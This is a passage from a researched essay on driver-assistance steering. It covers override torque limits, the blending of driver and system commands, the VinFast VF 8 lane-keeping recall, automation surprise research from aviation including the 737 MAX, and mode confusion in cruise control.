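These values are in internal units, not newton-metres. One unit on the driver's torque sensor may not equal one unit of requested torque, and the same request can produce different torque in different cars. The code limits some models with "significantly more torque than most" to 70 percent of the usual maximum. In the Ioniq 5, the driver must apply 250 units before the system starts to yield, five times as many as in the older cars. The override may be stiffer, or the sensor may just have finer graduations.

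The times are easier to compare because they are in seconds for every car. In all three groups the torque fades faster than it builds up, which favours the driver. But on most of the older cars, a driver who pushes the wheel as hard as she can may still meet some resistance for about half a second, because the code lowers the torque request by at most 7 units every hundredth of a second.

The code for Toyotas makes no allowance for the driver. It limits the torque request, which can reach 1,500 units, to no more than 350 units above the torque the motor is delivering. Presumably Toyota's own power-steering unit handles yielding to the driver. A full request takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to build up and about 0.6 seconds to fade, much the same as on the Hyundais.

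### Blending the two commands

Software can also mix what the driver wants with what the system wants:

u = α·u_driver + (1 − α)·u_system

Here u is the steering command that reaches the wheels, and α is the driver's share of authority. At α = 1 the driver steers alone, and at α = 0 the system does. An ordinary steering column does a rough version of this even if no one designed it to, because it adds the driver's torque to the system's.

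Averaging sounds like a fair compromise, and it works when the two commands are close together. It fails when something solid lies between them. Take a road that splits around a barrier, as at Mountain View, and suppose that turning the wheel 3 to 6 degrees left takes the car safely into the exit lane, while 3 to 6 degrees right keeps it safely in the through lane. Anything in between hits the barrier. (The degrees are invented.) The driver steers 4 degrees right and the system 5 degrees left, so both have chosen a safe course. Counting right as positive,

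u = 4α − 5(1 − α) = 9α − 5

If the driver and the system have equal shares of the steering, the car steers half a degree left and hits the barrier. It avoids the barrier by following the driver only if her share is at least 0.89, and by following the system only if her share is 0.22 or less. Any share between those values causes a crash, even though either command alone would have avoided one.

The set of safe commands is not convex, meaning that some commands between two safe ones are unsafe. But if the driver had chosen 3 degrees right and the system 6 degrees right, any blend of the two would have been safe.

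A fixed share also weakens the system's corrections when the driver is asleep and supplies no command. An α of 0.5 halves every correction, so a car that needs 4 degrees to stay on the road gets 2. Designers can avoid this by letting α rise with the driver's effort, from near 0 when she does nothing to near 1 when she pushes. But α then has to pass through the dangerous middle values as it rises. It should do so quickly and well before the car reaches the barrier, though the quick change brings back some of the jolt.

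### How far the car moves before the driver reacts

All three methods start with a driver who is already pushing back. A driver surprised by the car's push needs time to react, and the car moves sideways in the meantime. Engineers use the term "controllability" for whether an ordinary driver could still prevent harm.

*Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, sets out two requirements. The driver must be able to retake manual control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. Following two ISO standards, the developers take this to mean that the car must need at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, even when the system applies maximum steering.

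If the sideways acceleration a is constant, the car moves ½at² in t seconds, so moving 1 metre in 0.9 seconds requires about 2.5 metres per second squared, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Torque Interceptor 2 has nearly the same limit. Its designers require the car to take at least 1.7 seconds to cross a 3.7-metre lane, which limits the acceleration to about 2.6 metres per second squared.

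By comparison, the gentle corrections in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues peaked at 0.09 g, or 0.88 metres per second squared. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

| Time before the driver responds | Sideways movement at 0.88 m/s² | Sideways movement at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.11 m | 0.31 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.44 m | 1.25 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.99 m | 2.8 m |

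At the gentle rate, a driver who takes a full second to react is still in her lane. At openpilot's limit, she is 40 centimetres over the line before she reacts, and she then has to stop the sideways movement. The limit therefore protects a driver who has her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. It does much less for one who has to work out what is happening, and openpilot's developers say they require an alert driver.

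*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the time from a visible problem to the start of a driver's response at a fraction of a second at best, and at tens of seconds in complicated situations that require thought. It argues that any Level 2 system that relies on the driver to intervene must allow for that delay. Drivers probably respond to a push from the steering wheel near the quick end of the range, because they feel it directly in their arms and their natural response is to hold on. Both of the Mountain View driver's successful overrides fit this, but he had his hands on the wheel at a spot where he had reason to expect trouble, and two corrections by one driver are weak evidence of how others would respond.

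### The VinFast VF 8

In 2025 the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast recalled every VF 8 electric SUV sold in the United States because drivers could find the car's steering assistance hard to override.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened its inquiry on 10 September 2024 after receiving 14 reports from owners of 2023 and 2024 models (*ODI Resume*, 2024). The investigation covered an estimated 3,118 cars, so there was about one report for every 220. Reporting is voluntary, so the true rate could be much higher. The owners alleged that lane keeping assist activated in error, had difficulty detecting lanes, steered wrongly and was difficult to override. NHTSA summarised the problem as "high control effort".

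According to Carscoops, one owner claimed that the car had jerked the steering wheel so hard in turns that it nearly hit a concrete wall, and that this had happened about 30 times since delivery. Another said that the system constantly tugged back to the centre and was impossible to disable, and was afraid to drive the car at all. NHTSA opened the case to find out how much of these allegations was true.

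In the most serious complaint described in *VinFast VF 8 Lane Keep Assist Recall Closes Federal Investigation*, a former VF 8 owner told NHTSA that the steering wheel had once moved to the right by itself and that he or she had regained control. The former owner also described a crash in which a coworker's car hit a pole and a tree and caught fire, killing the coworker and the three family members in the car. The former owner had not seen a steering fault in that crash but was concerned that the same thing had happened again.

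NHTSA had no evidence that lane keeping assist played a part in the crash when it opened the investigation, and it found none later. It also concluded that the conditions of the crash did not match those in its testing. These findings do not establish what caused the crash, but they do mean that nobody should cite the four deaths as a consequence of the steering defect.

The tests confirmed part of what owners had described. NHTSA's engineers found that the system could make the car "deviate laterally outside of the intended travel lane" on sweeping curves. VinFast's own testing, together with feedback from the agency, showed the system "hugging the inside line". A driver who wants to stay in the middle of the lane must then hold the wheel against the system's pull throughout the curve, which is the long conflict described above.

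VinFast notified NHTSA of the recall on 28 August 2025 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V559* (2025). The recall covered 6,314 cars from the 2023 to 2025 model years, and VinFast estimated that all of them had the defect. It said that in certain wide and sweeping turns, the assistance can activate and steer in ways that are difficult for the driver to override. It attributed the problem to "the tuning of torque ratios for the various ADAS functionalities" (ADAS means advanced driver-assistance systems). VinFast does not define the ratios, but the obvious reading is that the system's share of the steering was too large compared with the driver's. VinFast stated that the defect had caused no crashes or injuries in the United States.

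A software update was to change three things:

- reduce the vibration of the steering wheel when the assistance activates
- make it easier for the driver to override
- slow the transition from the car to the driver

The second change lowers the force needed to override the system. The third most likely reduces the jolt, since a slower transition gives the driver's arms time to ease off. VinFast was sensible to make both changes, because lower force alone would still leave an abrupt release.

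The remedy does not change how the car detects lanes, although owners had complained about that too. VinFast treated the problem as a badly executed correction rather than a misread road, and lighter steering torque will not help a camera find the line. VinFast also gives no override force in newtons, before or after the update, so an outsider cannot tell whether the VF 8 was above 50 N or well below it. The form has spaces for a federal safety standard that the car fails to meet, and VinFast left them blank. A system can evidently be recalled for being too hard to override without breaking any numerical limit.

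VinFast and the regulator also describe the danger slightly differently. VinFast says drivers "unfamiliar" with the assistance may find the level and feel of its intervention unexpected, which may increase the risk of a crash. NHTSA's *Unexpected Steering Wheel Movement* (2025), the letter acknowledging the recall, says a steering wheel that moves unexpectedly may increase that risk, and doesn't mention unfamiliar drivers. NHTSA's wording fits the complaints better, because an owner who reports 30 incidents is hardly unfamiliar with the car, and expecting the pull does not make it weaker.

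The US recall was to begin on 31 October 2025. *VinFast VF 8 Recall Issued After Lane Keep Assist Complaints* lists another 3,019 cars in Canada, for a total of 9,333.

### What the lane systems prevent

The case for letting steering assistance resist the driver depends on the crashes it prevents, which need to be assessed separately for lane keeping assist and lane centering.

The Australian estimate for lane keeping assist together with emergency lane keeping was 22 percent fewer fatal lane-departure crashes. Such estimates depend on how performance in tests carries over to real roads. In *Applying Lane Keeping Support Test Track Performance to Real-Word Crash Data*, Wiacek, Forkenbrock and colleagues tested five cars on a track and compared the results with real crashes in which drivers had drifted out of their lanes. This comparison shows what the equipment could do if it were switched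 on and working, but not how many drivers get no benefit because they found the system annoying and turned it off.

The estimates also do not show how much of the benefit depends on force. A drifting driver who is not steering offers no resistance, so a weak push may save her as well as a strong one. Extra force matters only when the driver resists the correction.

None of this evidence applies to lane centering. Each push from lane keeping assist may prevent a crash, whereas lane centering mostly steers when the driver would have steered well anyway. To measure its benefit, researchers would have to compare whole trips with and without it, on similar roads with similar drivers, and include crashes that happen because the driver stopped paying attention, such as the one in Mountain View. They should also not credit lane centering with preventing crashes that the emergency braking or lane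 departure warning in the same car prevented.

### Should the system yield to any input?

Making the system give way whenever the driver steers against it would be a blunt rule, but it would solve most of these problems. The driver is legally responsible, can see the cyclist and the yellow lines, and knows why she is moving over. When the software made a mistake, an attentive driver would feel no more than a nudge.

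The usual reply is that a system that always yields cannot help the drivers who need it most. IoT World Today's *NHTSA Probes EV Maker’s Driver-Assistance Tech Over Safety Concerns* quotes VinFast's website telling customers to think of lane keeping assist as "distracted or drowsy driver detection". A drowsy driver may well have a hand on the wheel. An arm resting on the side of the rim with a weight of one kilogram exerts about 10 N, or 1.9 N·m at a radius of 0.19 metres. Under the illustrative shrinking rule, that would cut the system's permitted torque from 3 N·m to 1.2 N·m, so a sleeping driver's slumped arm would overpower the system.

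Any input is therefore too low a threshold for override, because a driver may turn the wheel unintentionally or by misjudgment. That argument for resisting the driver applies only in those two cases. A driver who has let go of the wheel, or who holds it without steering, produces little or no torque, so even a system that always yields to the driver could correct her drift at full strength. At Mountain View, Autosteer detected no torque in the final seconds. Requiring more force to override it would have made no difference then, and would have made it harder for the driver to steer the car back on the two earlier occasions.

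The startled driver is the harder case. Someone who wakes with the car on the verge and wrenches the wheel toward the oncoming lane applies a large torque very quickly, as does someone swerving around a child. The sensor in the steering column can't distinguish the two for the first few tenths of a second, so a system built to resist one would also resist the other. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes might distinguish them, but until they do so reliably, it seems better for the system to yield. A driver reacting to a real hazard may have no other way to avoid a crash, whereas the brakes can still help the startled driver.

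A driver can also steer deliberately and be wrong. Euro NCAP's definition of emergency lane keeping includes corrections when the car is about to drift into oncoming or overtaking traffic. A driver who begins to pull out in front of a car she has not seen is steering on purpose, but the system may have detected that car. A firm half-second push on the wheel would warn her faster than a dashboard light. The sensors can also be wrong, though, and if she keeps steering after the push, she has probably looked and decided to continue.

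UN Regulation 79 requires that the driver be able to override the system by deliberate action, which is a better standard than letting any input override it. That suggests a system that keeps steering against the roughly 2 N·m of torque from a resting arm, yields well before the 9.5 N·m that the 50 N limit allows, and fades out over about half a second. These figures come from rough arithmetic, and engineers would have to test them on real drivers, including weak and tired ones. A car could also monitor changes in torque, because a resting arm pulls more steadily than a driver who is steering.

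A system that intervenes earlier needs less force. Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track* describes 2025 motor-racing research on software that keeps a human driver from losing control. Many such systems leave the driver alone until the last moment and then override her completely, which can feel abrupt. The researchers propose a filter that works between the driver's inputs and the car in real time and preserves more of her freedom. Everyone agrees where the edge of a race track is, but the limits on a public road are less clear, so intervening earlier there also means more pushes against drivers who were right.

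Some newer functions avoid the conflict by steering with the driver. VinFast began selling the 2027 VF 8 in the United States in September 2026 with Evasive Steering Assist, which adds torque to speed up a driver's swerve when braking alone will not avoid an obstacle. This helps a driver who has chosen the right way around the obstacle complete the swerve sooner, but if the detection is false and the driver has only flinched, the added torque will amplify the flinch.

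## Automation surprise

An unwanted push on the steering wheel is harder to handle when the driver did not expect it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term "automation surprise" for cases where an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Most of what they know about it comes from airliners, because pilots began supervising computers long before drivers did.

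### What the term means

The usual definition comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. Woods and Sarter repeat it in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a 1998 report for NASA: an automation surprise occurs when "actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system" surprise the crew. They also collected questions pilots asked when describing such incidents, including "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", both of which the driver in the roadworks could ask.

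According to Woods and Sarter, an automation surprise starts when what the crew believe the automation will do differs from what it is set to do, perhaps because a pilot entered a wrong value or because the automation changed mode by itself. The crew notice later, for example when the plane flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. They usually notice from the plane's behaviour rather than from the displays that show what the automation is doing, so they may have little time left to recover.

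Researchers disagree about whether a person must notice the automation's behavior for it to count as an automation surprise. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, quote a definition by Sidney Dekker that requires only that the automation do something the crew neither expected nor had just commanded. For cars, they prefer to use the term only when the driver notices. Dekker's definition covers the fatal Mountain View crash, in which Autosteer steered into the gore while the driver presumably expected it to stay in the lane. Carsten and Martens's usage excludes that crash because the driver gave no sign of noticing. Their usage suits research on how surprised drivers react, but a safety count based on it would miss some of the worst cases.

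Carsten and Martens also distinguish the absence of an expected action from the presence of an unexpected one. They treat the unexpected action as the dangerous kind, and their examples of absence are harmless, such as a car that does not speed up when the limit rises. But with steering, the absence of an expected action can also be dangerous. The Passat on the airfield stopped steering halfway round a bend and ran off the painted road.

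### Three conditions, applied to steering

Woods and Sarter conclude that surprise is most likely when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of how it behaves in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Lane keeping assist is designed to act without a command, because a driver who has fallen asleep cannot ask for a correction. Emergency lane keeping can act even if the driver never switched it on. The driver does turn on lane centering, but may have done so an hour earlier, and Honda's version can suspend itself and resume several times in that hour.

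The driver will almost certainly have gaps in her understanding of the system. To predict the push in the roadworks, she would have to know that the software measures her distance from the white lines, that signalling would cancel the push in some cars, and that crossing the line smoothly would not. She learns little of this from everyday driving, because on most days the white lines are the right ones to follow.

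Carsten and Martens reviewed the displays of Level 2 cars then on sale. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance was switched on but not working properly. If no sound accompanied the change, a driver watching the road would probably notice the problem only when the car began to drift. Tesla and BMW also coloured the lane lines that the car had detected, but the display could show the lines as detected even while the car was driving out of the lane. Newer displays may be better.

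Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from its "observability", which depends on how much mental work a person needs to get meaning from it. A grey symbol is available but not very observable. A push on the wheel is hard to miss, but the car is already steering by the time the driver feels it, and she still has to work out why.

Carmakers can't remove the first condition without removing the assistance, so they have to work on the other two. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that show what the automation is about to do. In a car, such a display might highlight the line that is about to trigger a correction, but giving drivers enough notice is difficult. The cars that Nguyen and colleagues tested began correcting an average of 0.66 seconds before crossing the line, so one second's notice would require predicting the crossing about 1.7 seconds ahead. Many drivers would steer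 back within that second, and the display would then have shown a correction that didn't happen.

### Startle, malfunction and mode confusion

Startle is a reflex that makes a person blink and tense up within a fraction of a second of something sudden and intense, whatever she believes about the car. Surprise depends on what she expected. A driver who knows that her car jerks the wheel may still flinch, while one who discovers in a bend that lane centering has quietly stopped may be surprised without being startled. *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likens some passengers' momentary emotional reactions to "automation startle", which need not develop into a wider failure of understanding.

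The difference between startle and surprise matters for tuning driver-assist systems. The slow correction by the car that performed well in ANCAP's pilot is unlikely to startle anyone, but it could still surprise a driver who saw no reason for it.

Automation can surprise a driver without malfunctioning, when nothing is broken and the system works as its designers intended. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes "literal-minded" automation, which cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, and so takes an action that would be right somewhere else. Steering toward an obsolete white line is an example. A malfunction can also occur without surprise, if a clear message appears and the driver takes over.

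Mode confusion is one of several causes of automation surprise. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined reports that airline crews had filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012, and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. The aircraft's behaviour surprised them in 73 percent of these cases, and an unexpected mode change did so in only 10 cases, or 4.3 percent. Mode confusion may have caused more of the surprises than that, because a pilot who is wrong about the mode may first notice a wrong altitude.

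Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases. Pilots' actions triggered 66 percent of these and technical systems 24 percent. In just over half of the cases that pilots triggered, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, for instance by entering a new route. Similarly, the driver in the roadworks sets off the push by following the temporary markings.

### Is the person at fault?

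One explanation of automation surprise, from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, is that people come to trust a reliable system too much, so they check it less and lose track of what it is doing. On this view, the remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency, largely through training.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed another explanation in 2016. People continually fit what they see to their current understanding of the situation, and they tend to overlook what does not fit until the mismatch becomes too large. They are surprised when they realise that their understanding is wrong and start looking for a better one. Researchers call this process sensemaking. Even competent, attentive people overlook mismatches, so the remedy is to make the system easier to understand and to prepare people for ambiguous situations.

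Both explanations involve a faulty mental model. In the first, it is a defect in the person, while in the second, anyone would probably develop it after using a system that reveals little about itself.

The two cases already described point to different explanations. Complacency cannot explain the surprise in the roadworks, because the driver is watching the road and holding the wheel. At Mountain View, the driver had seen the fault himself and complained about it, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation and complacency fits better. The fit is still imperfect, because according to Parasuraman and Manzey a single bad experience can reduce trust considerably. The driver had probably had two such experiences, yet he was still not steering at the same spot four days later.

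### De Boer and Dekker's test

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to decide between the two explanations with a questionnaire. They asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 200 who replied, 180 described an event. De Boer and Dekker had selected three questions for which the two explanations predicted different answers.

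| Question | Expected from overtrust | Expected from sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% chose 4 or more on a 6-point scale |
| Who discovered the surprise? | A colleague or an alert | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% named "system malfunction"; details below |

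They concluded that sensemaking fitted on all three points. The evidence leans that way, but less strongly than they claim.

The result on trust is the most convincing, but these pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and one more odd experience would hardly change their opinion of an autopilot. The owner of a new car might react differently.

The wording of the survey probably inflated the 89 percent. Pilots asked about the last time they exclaimed at the automation will tend to remember an event they noticed themselves. No pilot in the survey said that air traffic control had discovered the surprise. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, however, controllers noticed first, or at the same time as the pilots, in 20 percent of cases. When the plane had gone off course, controllers noticed before the pilots in 63 percent of cases. Drivers have nobody outside the car to notice a surprise for them.

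Pilots' answers about the causes of surprise are the weakest support for sensemaking. The largest category is "system malfunction", which De Boer and Dekker count as a sign that the pilot misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That is reasonable and fits Trippe and Mauro's reports, in which 24 percent of triggers were technical, but the category supports sensemaking only if this reinterpretation is accepted.

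The percentages also use different bases. Pilots could name several causes, and they named 315 in all. The paper reports too much trust, named 38 times, as 12 percent of those causes, but it reports malfunction as 63 percent of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust is 21 percent. The paper gives 19 percent for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. If that is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the opposite of what the sensemaking explanation was supposed to show.

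De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that the volunteers reported on themselves from memory. They also report that the answers were very unlikely to be random, but neither explanation predicts random answers.

The practical advice to work on the system instead of blaming the operator still holds for cars, because a carmaker can redesign a display for every buyer but has no way to train them all.

### How often it happens, and how well pilots understand it

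From the same survey, De Boer and Hurts (2017) estimate in *Automation surprise* that a Dutch airline pilot experiences about three surprises a year. At the survey's median of 28 flights a month, that is one surprise in roughly 110 flights. Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged the aircraft. Pilots reported more surprises if they had less flying experience, used more complex control modes or worked duty periods of over eight hours.

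This does not establish a comparable rate for cars. Still, the VinFast owner alleged about 30 steering incidents since delivery, which is how many automation surprises an average Dutch pilot would have in ten years.

Pilots may learn from experience to expect a behaviour without understanding its cause. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots descriptions of surprising events in which the automation was working properly, and asked what had caused the events. Each pilot saw three of the five events, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

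| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| The plane turns sharply to join the radio beam to the runway and flies through it | 74 of 89 (83%) |
| The plane keeps climbing after the pilot sets a new, lower altitude | 44 of 89 (49%) |
| The plane flies straight on after takeoff although the pilot has selected a turn | 86 of 178 (48%) |
| The plane does not join the approach to a newly entered runway | 26 of 89 (29%) |
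| The plane misses the required heights in a correctly programmed descent | 19 of 89 (21%) |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but in its table 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.)

The best-understood event could also happen to a human pilot, since anyone who approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it. The middle two depend on rules that do not exist in manual flying, such as a minimum height before the autopilot will turn. In the last two, the flight computer uses data and calculations that the pilot cannot easily see.

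The Passat's failure in the bend probably belongs with the middle group. A driver would understand a car running wide because its tyres had lost grip, but would have much more trouble guessing that the steering had stopped because of a limit on sideways acceleration while the tyres still had plenty of grip.

The pilots' rank, flying hours and source of training did not predict how well they did, even though the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. This is compatible with De Boer and Hurts's finding that experienced pilots report fewer surprises. For example, a driver who commutes through the same roadworks for a week learns to expect the pull, but if she doesn't know that old white lines cause it, the next roadworks will surprise her again.

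### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, concentrates on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, because its crew did not know about the function that was pushing the plane's nose down.

That function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On the Lion Air flight, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. At takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Other alerts showed that the left and right instrument readings did not match. When the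 crew retracted the flaps, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, they unknowingly armed MCAS, and it began to push the nose down because of the false reading.

The natural response is to pull back on the column. On the 737, a switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the motor that moves the stabilizer when the pilot pulls against a nose-down movement. Pulling back would have worked if the autopilot had been at fault. But the designers had the switch disabled whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. The pilots had no way to predict whether pulling back would stop the motor.

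The captain could move the stabilizer back with a thumb switch. He used it to keep the plane flying through 21 activations of MCAS, apparently without telling his first officer he was doing so. After he handed over the controls, the first officer did not use the switch enough, and the plane dived into the water.

Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error because the pilots could not tell which mode the system was in. The label only half fits, because Woods and Sarter describe a mode error as requiring both a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes and a person who has lost track of the mode. The 737 MAX was such a machine, but the Lion Air crew had not lost track of MCAS, since nobody had told them about it. The surprise also began with the false sensor reading, before MCAS activated.

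Telling pilots about such a function might not be enough either. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, and they crashed too.

A misread lane line similarly produces a response that would be correct if the input were true, but that opposes a person who can see it is wrong. Barshi and colleagues think the MAX captain may not have fully noticed the forward pressure on the column because the column was shaking in his hands throughout the flight. A car that vibrates the steering wheel as a warning while it steers could mask its own steering force in the same way.

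The comparison with aviation fails in other respects. The Lion Air crew had time to look for a checklist, while a driver being pushed toward a truck in the next lane may have only a second to react. But she can brake and pull over, which a pilot in flight cannot do. Pilots also work in pairs and practise handling failures in simulators, whereas a driver usually has only the owner's manual. She is therefore likely to know less about her car than pilots know about their aircraft, even though the car is much simpler.

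The biggest difference between lane software and MCAS is in the force. Lane software applies a capped torque that the driver can overcome, and the push ends when the software stops requesting it, so holding firm is usually enough. In the 737 MAX, the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it until somebody moved it back. If an activation was not corrected, the next one added to it, so holding firm was not enough.

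### Surprise in automated cars

Dong and colleagues tested whether a car that was working correctly could still surprise its passengers. They drove 20 people twice along a 17-kilometre route near Eindhoven, in the back of a car with a hidden human driver, and asked them to imagine that the car was highly automated. The passengers watched a video of funny animals while the car changed lanes, overtook and at one point slowed suddenly. On one trip, a wristband vibrated before some of these events.

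The passengers were surprised anyway. One saw no car in front and could not understand some harsh braking. Another expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle, but it did not. A passenger absorbed in the video felt "overwhelmed" on realising how far the car had gone. Some people hardly looked up, while others spent up to 66 percent of a trip looking around. Those who watched the road formed their own view of what the car should do, so they could more easily notice when it did something else.

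Attention may therefore lead people to notice more surprises, even though it makes each one safer. Dong and colleagues cite Banks and Stanton's argument that experienced users may be more prone to surprise because they have firmer expectations. De Boer and Hurts found the reverse among pilots. Both may be right if experience first gives people expectations and only later corrects them.

Dong and colleagues argue that surprise is a normal part of learning how an automated car behaves, and that designers should not simply try to prevent it. That is reasonable for a passenger watching a video with no controls, but the case for prevention is much stronger when a driver's steering wheel moves while she is passing a cyclist. A study of 20 back-seat passengers can't show how that driver would react.

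### What surprised drivers may do next

A surprised driver may overcorrect, freeze, or later switch the system off. None of the studies above measured how often drivers do these things, so the evidence comes mainly from the mechanics of the car and the behavior of pilots.

Carsten and Martens warn that an unexpected action can become dangerous if the driver responds abruptly. Suppose a driver steers too hard against a correction and, after the correction ends, the car accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared, about a tenth of gravity. After one second, it has moved half a metre sideways and is drifting at 1 metre per second, twice the fastest drift that the European rules require emergency lane keeping to correct. The driver therefore cannot rely on the system to correct the mistake.

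A driver who freezes, by contrast, leaves the system in charge of the steering. If she was drifting off the road, that may save her. In the roadworks, it takes her back toward the white lines and whatever is now between them. She has to judge which situation she is in before she can know whether to resist.

In the 200 cases in which Trippe and Mauro could compare the automation before and after the surprise, 45 percent of flight crews switched to manual control. The rest recovered with some automation still on, many at the same level as before. They had intermediate settings to fall back on, whereas the driver of a car with lane keeping assist may only be able to turn it on or off.

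Switching a system off is a sensible response to some surprises. Turning off lane centering before roadworks does little harm if the driver remembers that she is now steering alone. Leaving lane keeping assist off permanently is riskier, because it can't help if she dozes off. If the Australian estimate of 22 percent fewer fatal lane-departure crashes is for systems that stay on, and a quarter of drivers with average risk switched theirs off, the benefit would fall to about 16.5 percent.

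Emergency lane keeping limits this loss by coming back on at every start, which protects drivers who forget to turn it back on. But it can also surprise a driver who has switched off lane centering after a bad experience. Emergency lane keeping may still be on, and it can steer the car when she believes she has turned steering assistance off.

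## Mode error and mode confusion

A driver who turns off lane centering and then feels emergency lane keeping move the wheel was wrong about which systems were on. This is mode confusion, a concept that predates lane cameras and began with much simpler machines.

### From text editors to autopilots

In a text editor with a typing mode and a command mode, the D key might type a letter in typing mode and delete a line in command mode. A writer who begins a word with D, thinking the editor is in typing mode when it is in command mode, loses a line of text even though she pressed the key she meant to press.

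In 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman included this mistake, the mode error, in a classification of human slips. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote his later advice that anyone who wants more such errors should "change the rules" from one mode to another.

Early research on mode errors mostly concerned devices like word processors, which did nothing until the user gave a command. An autopilot, however, can change mode without any action by the pilot, because the plane has reached an altitude the pilot entered long before or is close to an unsafe condition. The pilot can then get into trouble by failing to act.

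Sarter and Woods therefore separate errors of commission from errors of omission. A driver makes an error of commission if she presses the lane-centering button to turn the system on when it is already on, and so turns it off. She makes an error of omission if she lets the car run wide in a bend because she wrongly believes lane centering is steering. With the text editor, only errors of commission do harm.

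Mode awareness, which Sarter and Woods define as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does, prevents both mode error and mode confusion. It requires the pilot to know the current mode, what will end it, and what comes next.

Their main example is the 1990 crash of an Airbus at Bangalore. On their account, the pilot put the plane into a mode called "open descent" without realising it. In that mode the engines go to idle, the plane keeps its speed by descending, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. One of at least three ways to enter the mode was to select a lower altitude while the plane was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. The pilot probably did not know he was that close, and the same selection a little earlier would not have triggered the mode. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the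 engines to recover from idle.

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator, with events chosen to expose gaps in their understanding. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 65 percent did not know that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he was just following standard procedure. Some pilots could describe the relevant settings afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it, which shows that a person can know a mode's rules and still fail to act on them. The scenario was deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not measure how often pilots are confused on ordinary flights.

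### A cruise control with a long memory

Cars had the same problem before they could steer themselves. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (1997), Andre and Degani describe how Degani set his cruise control to 40 mph in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about 10 miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was engaged. He took an exit that ran downhill and then up to a bend at a busy intersection, and lifted his foot to slow down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control began to accelerate the car. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was empty at the time.

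Andre and Degani describe the car and driver together as a set of states, with events that move them between states. The last column below follows from their description.

| Cruise control | Who controls the speed | If the driver's foot is off the pedals and the car slows to 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | It keeps slowing |
| On, no speed set | Driver | It keeps slowing |
| On, 40 mph stored, driver has braked | Driver | It keeps slowing |
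| Engaged at 40 mph, driver overriding with the accelerator | Driver | Cruise control takes over |
| Engaged at 40 mph and active | Cruise control | It holds 40 mph |

Degani was in the situation described in the fourth row of the table but behaved as though he were in one of the first three. The switches were in the same position whether he had set no speed or was overriding a set one, so even a driver who had memorised the whole table could not have told from the controls what would happen when he lifted his foot off the accelerator.

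The general condition is easy to write down. Let d(s) be everything the driver can perceive about the system in state s, and let r(s, x) be the system's response to an input x. The design is ambiguous if there are two states for which

d(s₁) = d(s₂) but r(s₁, x) ≠ r(s₂, x)

for at least one input x. The input can be something the driver does, such as lifting her foot, or something that happens on the road.

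This condition does not always cause trouble, because a driver who remembers setting the speed can tell the two states apart. Andre and Degani exclude memory on purpose because they think a display should make it unnecessary, which is a reasonable standard for designers but not a finding about drivers. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite research in which up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was engaged. Degani, Michael Shafto and Alex Kirlik later developed the description of modes in *Modes in Human-Machine Systems* (1999).

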